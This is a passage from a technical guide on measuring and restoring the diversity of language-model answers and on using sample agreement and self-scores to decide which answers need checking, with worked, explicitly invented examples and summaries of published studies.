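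The stated probabilities may still be informative when the question is about a fact. If the model gives 14 March 98% and the other four dates 0.5% each, it expresses much more confidence than if it gives each date 20%. In tests by Wang and Zhang, probabilities for several candidate answers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as semantic entropy did. But like other stated confidences, these probabilities tend to be too high, so a tester has to check them against questions with known answers.

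The alternatives can also suggest answers to check. A model that always names Mercury as the hottest planet might list Venus second when asked for five candidates, whereas ten separate answers would all be Mercury. The list doesn't show which planet is right, though, and a model that gives Venus 5% may give wrong planets the same probability.

### Other ways to restore variety

String Seed of Thought is also a prompting method, but the model still gives one response per call. The model writes a random string of characters and then uses it to choose an answer, for example by adding up numbers assigned to the characters and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options.

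The method turns many weakly random choices into one strongly random choice. Suppose a model asked to flip a coin answers heads 90% of the time. If it instead writes 20 flips, each with the same bias and independent of the others, the number of tails will be even with probability

½ × (1 + 0.8²⁰) ≈ 50.6%

Choosing by whether that number is odd or even is therefore almost fair. With ten flips, the split would be about 55% to 45%. The calculation fails if the model tends to write the same string each time or gets the arithmetic wrong.

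Because each call is separate, the model doesn't have to keep track of its earlier responses. The method suits tasks where someone can specify the options and their proportions, such as assigning a random character type to each story. The user chooses the proportions, so the results, like a list, don't show how certain the model is of a fact.

A more direct approach is to restore part of the base model. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replaced a block of neighbouring layers in a post-trained model with the same layers from its base version. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they restored six middle layers. This required no further training, and the combined model takes the same amount of compute to run as the original.

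To choose the block, they tested every possible one on prompts such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]". They measured how much probability the model gave to valid answers and how evenly it spread that probability. They then chose the block with the highest entropy among those that kept at least 90% of the post-trained model's validity score. The search took 30 minutes to an hour on one graphics processor.

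Across three models, restoring the chosen layers raised diversity on poems, stories and jokes by an average of 42.5% and lowered quality by 2.1%. On questions with many valid answers, the number of different correct answers rose by about 170%, while the share of answers that were correct fell by 1.8%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network instead made little difference. Combining the method with verbalized sampling preserved the gains.

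The restored models also found more correct solutions to school maths problems, with between one and 64 tries. That comparison favours them, because the researchers had picked problems that the original model got wrong at temperature 0. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method also requires the weights of both the base and the post-trained version, which users of most commercial models can't access.

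A developer can instead train a model to be random when a prompt calls for it. If the prompt asks for a random whole number from 0 to 5, the training target would give each of the six numbers a probability of one in six. As with the fine-tuning on human survey answers described earlier, the developer has to decide what the right distribution is, which is easy for numbers but much harder for stories.

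Training also takes longer. Zhang, Wang and Soh put the time to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model for diversity at about three days. But users would then get varied answers from an ordinary prompt, without requesting, paying for and reading a list. The developer would also need to check that the training had not made the model vary its answers to questions with only one right answer.

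## A procedure for testing a model on your own questions

Someone who plans to use a model for a particular job can test it first on typical questions. The procedure below uses 300 questions with known answers and about 3,300 calls to models.

### The steps and their cost

1. Decide whether each question has one right answer or many good ones. If a prompt mixes the two, split each response into parts and test the parts separately. This takes no calls.
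2. Fix the prompt, model version, temperature, reasoning effort and number of samples, and write down the rule for when two answers count as the same. Then ask ten of the questions twice each and read every response in full (20 calls).
3. Draw ten samples for each of 200 questions, each in a new conversation (2,000 calls).
4. Cluster the answers. If they are names, dates or numbers, a program can do this without any calls. If a language model has to judge whether answers entail each other, with one call for each direction, ten matching answers take 18 calls and ten different ones take 90. Both figures exceed the cost of the samples, so it is better to ask for a short final answer in step 2.
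5. Show the model each question with its most common answer, in a fresh conversation, and ask how likely the answer is to be right (200 calls).
6. Compare the most common answers with the known ones. Someone who has not seen the agreement rates or scores should settle the unclear cases. This takes no calls.
7. Choose the lowest agreement rate at which the error rate is acceptable. A threshold chosen to suit one set of questions tends to look better on that set than on others, so confirm it on another 100 labelled questions (1,000 calls).
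8. Check the high-agreement answers against something other than the model, such as a reference work, a calculation or a second model's independent answer. A second model takes one call per answer, or 120 calls in the example below. On labelled questions, this step measures how many of the remaining errors the check would catch.

In everyday use, each new question takes up to ten calls. If the threshold is nine matching answers out of ten, the software can stop as soon as two samples fall outside the largest cluster, because the question can no longer pass. When the model is evenly split between two answers, this rule takes 5.5 calls on average instead of ten.

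### A factual example

In this invented example, a company tests a model on 200 questions about its products, sampling ten answers to each. The most common answer is right for 140 questions, so the error rate is 30%. The last two columns show the results if the company accepts every answer at or above that row's level of agreement.

| Samples that agree | Questions | Right | Share of questions accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
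|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 79 | 42.5% | 7% |
| 9 | 35 | 29 | 60% | 10% |
| 7 or 8 | 30 | 17 | 75% | 17% |
| 5 or 6 | 25 | 10 | 87.5% | 23% |
| 4 or fewer | 25 | 5 | 100% | 30% |

Suppose the company accepts answers on which at least nine samples agree and passes the rest to its staff. It accepts 120 answers, of which 108 are right. The error rate falls from 30% to 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 17%, so the company cannot yet promise its customers an error rate below 10%. Its staff receive the other 80 questions, of which the model got 48 wrong and 32 right.

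The other 12 errors are among the accepted answers. Requiring all ten samples to agree would send six of them to the staff, but also another 29 right answers. For the last six errors, all ten samples gave the same wrong answer, so no agreement threshold could separate them from the 79 unanimous right answers.

The last two columns of the table give points on a risk-coverage curve. To draw one, the tester sorts the answers from highest to lowest agreement, accepts them in that order, and plots the error rate among accepted answers (the risk) against the share accepted (the coverage). In this example, an uninformative signal would give a flat line at 30%. With a perfect signal, the risk would stay at zero until coverage reached 70%, then rise to 30%.

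A smaller area under the curve is better, but the area averages over every level of coverage, so a company that has to answer 60% of questions automatically should compare signals at 60% coverage. Ding plotted these curves for GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1, the model with the most agreement, had the highest risk, and GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest when told to reason step by step.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They recommend labelling a small sample before relying on agreement in a new subject, and reporting three figures. The table compares these figures for their study and the invented example.

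| Figure to report | Invented example | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among accepted answers | 10% | 5.8% |
| Share of all errors that the filter accepts | 20% | 60% |
| Share of accepted errors that are the same in every sample or version | 50% | 78% |

The filter on the financial questions let so many errors through because it accepted 89.7% of the results. By the researchers' counts, even the strictest threshold, which accepts only perfectly consistent results, would have let through about 58% of the errors.

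### What a self-score would have to do

The self-score can help identify the 12 accepted errors only if it is lower for those answers than for most of the 108 right ones. A score of 95 for all 120 answers would not separate the wrong from the right, even if the model gave much lower scores to its answers on the 80 questions that agreement had already filtered out. The tester should therefore calculate the AUROC within the high-agreement group as well as over the whole test.

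Suppose the staff have time to check the 24 accepted answers with the lowest scores. The table shows how many of the 12 errors they would find on average, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread.

| AUROC within the 120 answers | Errors found in the 24 checks | Error rate among the other 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.4 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 3.6 | 9% |
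| 0.77 | 6.3 | 6% |
| 0.89 | 8.9 | 3% |

In Wang's study, the best signal from a model's output had an AUROC of at most 0.63 on unanimous answers. If the staff used a self-score of that quality to choose 24 answers to check, they would find only one or two more errors than if they chose 24 at random. To find all 12 errors, they would have to check all 120 answers against a source that settles each question.

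Twelve errors are also too few to measure the score well. With 12 wrong answers and 108 right ones, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.60 runs from about 0.43 to 0.77. That range includes 0.50, so the score might be no better than chance. A tester who wants to rely on it needs to label several hundred more questions to find enough errors in the high-agreement group.

### Weighted votes and combined scores

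Self-scores can also help to choose between conflicting answers. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, introduced confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), a vote in which samples with higher self-scores count for more. If sample i has a score of cᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

T controls how much the scores matter and is separate from the sampling temperature. Suppose three samples answer 42 with scores of 0.5, and two answer 45 with scores of 0.9. With T at 1, the answer 42 wins with 50.1% of the weight. With T at 0.5, the answer 45 wins with 60%. A very large T gives a plain majority vote, and a T close to zero gives the answer from the single sample with the highest score. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T separately for each model and type of score, using 10% of their labelled questions.

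The tests covered nine open models and four sets of reasoning questions. With P(True) as the score, ten samples in a weighted vote were as accurate on average as 18.6 samples in a plain vote. With a written score from 0 to 100, ten weighted samples were as accurate as 14.4. When both methods used ten samples, P(True) weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, which would take a model from 70% to about 70.8%, and the written score raised it by 0.4%.

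A well-calibrated score may be useless for this kind of vote. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and scores every easy answer 0.95 and every hard answer 0.05. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but all ten answers to a question get the same score. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The right answer had the higher P(True) in 62.3% of pairs and the higher written score in 56.1%. A simple yes-or-no score had the lowest calibration error after rescaling, but it put the right answer first in only 52.2% of pairs and saved the fewest samples.

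Althoubi found no clear benefit from weighting. The study compared seven kinds of weighted vote with a plain vote of eight samples, for eight model configurations on five benchmarks, or 280 comparisons in all. With so many tests, some would appear significant by chance, so Althoubi required stronger evidence from each. None showed a significant improvement after this correction. Even without it, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

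These comparisons could not have detected gains as small as those of CISC. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases and disagreed in 1,010, fewer than four per comparison. Even four wins out of four for the weighted vote would happen by chance one time in 16. The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of all the disagreements. If the plain vote was right in the rest, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. The two studies are therefore compatible. Weighting may save samples when self-scores are informative, but a tester with 200 questions is unlikely to see any change in accuracy.

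Sakai and colleagues did find a significant gain on 12,032 questions. They sorted samples into 16 groups, gave each group's answer more weight if the group's samples agreed, and moved the remaining weight to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy rose from 40.7% with a plain vote across the groups to 42.2%. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, because the researchers counted every tied plain vote as wrong. The self-score, P(True), didn't help in their test. Its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Their model, Qwen3-1.7B, is much smaller than most of those used to test CISC.

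DINCO, described earlier, uses the self-score to estimate confidence in an answer rather than to choose one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin split a budget of ten into five samples and five rival answers that the model scores separately. The table compares this with agreement among ten samples. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that are hard even for leading models.

| Model and questions | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, DINCO | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, DINCO |
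|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.88 | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA, with token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.79 | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA, text only | 0.75 | 0.61 | 22% | 16% |

Without token probabilities, DINCO gave GPT-4.1 better-calibrated confidence than plain agreement did, but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, though DINCO's disadvantage was smaller. Plain agreement is therefore the better way to decide which answers to check when only the text of the responses is available. In the Qwen3-8B test, DINCO took 32% more computation than drawing ten samples.

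Simpler combinations show a similar pattern. Ding averaged the rankings from agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions. This reduced the calibration error from 30% to 13%, but the rank correlation with correctness was 0.30, compared with 0.31 for agreement alone. Althoubi's six-signal formula, fitted on one benchmark, did no better than agreement, on average, on the other four. A combined score can give more realistic percentages, but a tester should keep it only if it also improves decisions on new labelled questions.

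### Mistakes in testing an escalation signal

The company in the example could send its 80 low-agreement questions to a larger model instead of its staff. Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question on. In October 2026, they described several ways a test of such a system can mislead, most of them from their own experiments.

A tester can't tell whether semantic entropy adds information without comparing it with a simple predictor of difficulty, such as question length or topic. On invented arithmetic problems, entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A score based only on the number of digits and operations, which requires no model calls, achieved 0.84 and 0.83. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, entropy had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the number of calculation steps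 in the official solution. Entropy therefore added information on GSM8K but not on the arithmetic problems.

A signal can detect the small model's errors without showing whether the large model would correct them. On GSM8K, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 when the target changed from "the small model is wrong" to "the small model is wrong and the large model is right". The small model's samples may disagree just as much when neither model can answer a question, but passing that question to the large model doesn't help.

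**There may be too little room for improvement.** On the arithmetic problems, always using the large model gave 65.6% accuracy. Choosing the better model for every question would have given 67.7%, so even a perfect signal could add only about two points. In the company's case, suppose the larger model corrects ten of the 48 errors but replaces eight of the 32 right answers with wrong ones. Sending it all 80 questions would raise accuracy only from 70% to 71%.

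Sampling a small model repeatedly can cost more than calling a large model once. For their GSM8K models, Pishehvar and colleagues assumed that one large-model call cost as much as 12 small-model calls. With ten samples per question and 56% of questions passed on to the large model, the average cost per question was 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units, compared with 12 for calling the large model every time. With five samples and 55% passed on, the cost fell to 11.6 units, and accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone.

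A small pilot can be misleading. The model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.86 for detecting its errors in a pilot with 15 arithmetic problems, but only 0.43 with 96 problems. Drawing new samples for the same 96 problems also changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by almost 0.04, so differences between signals smaller than that may be noise.

Software bugs can look like findings about a model. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, the researchers' program graded only the last sentence of each response, but the answer often came earlier. In a small trial, grading the full text raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%. Reading the first 20 responses in step 2 would probably have exposed the bug.

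### A creative example

When a request has many good answers, the same procedure needs a different measure of success. In a second invented example, a library wants a slogan and compares three prompts for the same model. It collects 30 slogans with each prompt. Direct prompting takes 30 calls, while list prompting and verbalized sampling take six calls each, with five slogans per call, for a total of 42 calls.

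Someone mixes the slogans and removes any sign of which prompt produced them. One person then groups them by idea, such as "a quiet place" or "free adventures", and two others decide whether each slogan is good enough to use.

| Prompt | Different ideas | Chance that slogans from two calls share an idea | Good slogans out of 30 | Different ideas among the good slogans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 41% | 27 | 4 |
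| List | 12 | 10% | 24 | 9 |
| Verbalized sampling | 15 | 7% | 21 | 10 |

The third column compares only slogans from different calls, because six varied lists could still contain the same five ideas.

If the library needs one acceptable slogan, direct prompting is the safest choice, because 90% of its slogans are good. For a varied shortlist, either of the other prompts is much better. Verbalized sampling produced one more good idea than the list prompt, but also three more slogans to reject. With only six calls each, a difference of one idea is too small to show which is better.

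To compare the plain list with verbalized sampling properly, the library could repeat the test with 20 different requests, such as slogans for a reading club or a book sale. Testing all three prompts would take 840 calls. For each request, the library would count the good ideas from each method and subtract the list's count from verbalized sampling's. If the average difference were one idea, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 2.2. The library could then reasonably choose the plain list, which is simpler and gave fewer poor slogans.

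If 1,800 slogans are too many for people to rate, they can rate a random third of the slogans from each prompt and compare the number of good ideas in samples of equal size. This is safer than using the model's own scores, which may favour familiar text.

### Patterns and next checks

| Pattern | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All ten factual answers match | The model has learned the fact or a common mistake, or it favours one option's position | Look up the answer; shuffle the options and reword the question |
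| The answers split between two | The model is unsure, the question has two readings, or the clustering separates matching answers | Read all ten answers, clarify the question and sample again |
| Nearly every answer is different | The model is guessing, the question has many good answers, or the software extracts the wrong text | Read the full responses, then look up the answer |
| Answers match under one wording but change under another | The wording affects the answer, or the two versions ask different things | Have a person compare the wordings, then look up the answer |
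| Two models each repeat a different answer | At least one has learned a mistake, or they read the question differently | Use a source that does not depend on either model |
| The answers conflict, but every score is about 95 | The model is overconfident | Use the agreement rate, and recalibrate the scores on labelled questions |
| Separate calls agree, but a list of five contains five answers | The request for a list makes the model supply alternatives | Judge uncertainty by the separate calls, and look up any plausible alternative |
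| Ten creative responses share one idea | The model has collapsed, the request is too narrow, or the service reuses stored replies | Turn off stored replies, then try a list prompt |
| Creative responses are varied but poor | The list is too long, the temperature is too high, or the prompt demands unlikely responses | Ask for fewer at a time and count only the different ideas that people rate as good |
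| Accepted answers are wrong more often in use than in the test | The new questions are harder, the model has changed, or the threshold suited the test set by chance | Label a fresh sample from current use and choose the threshold again |
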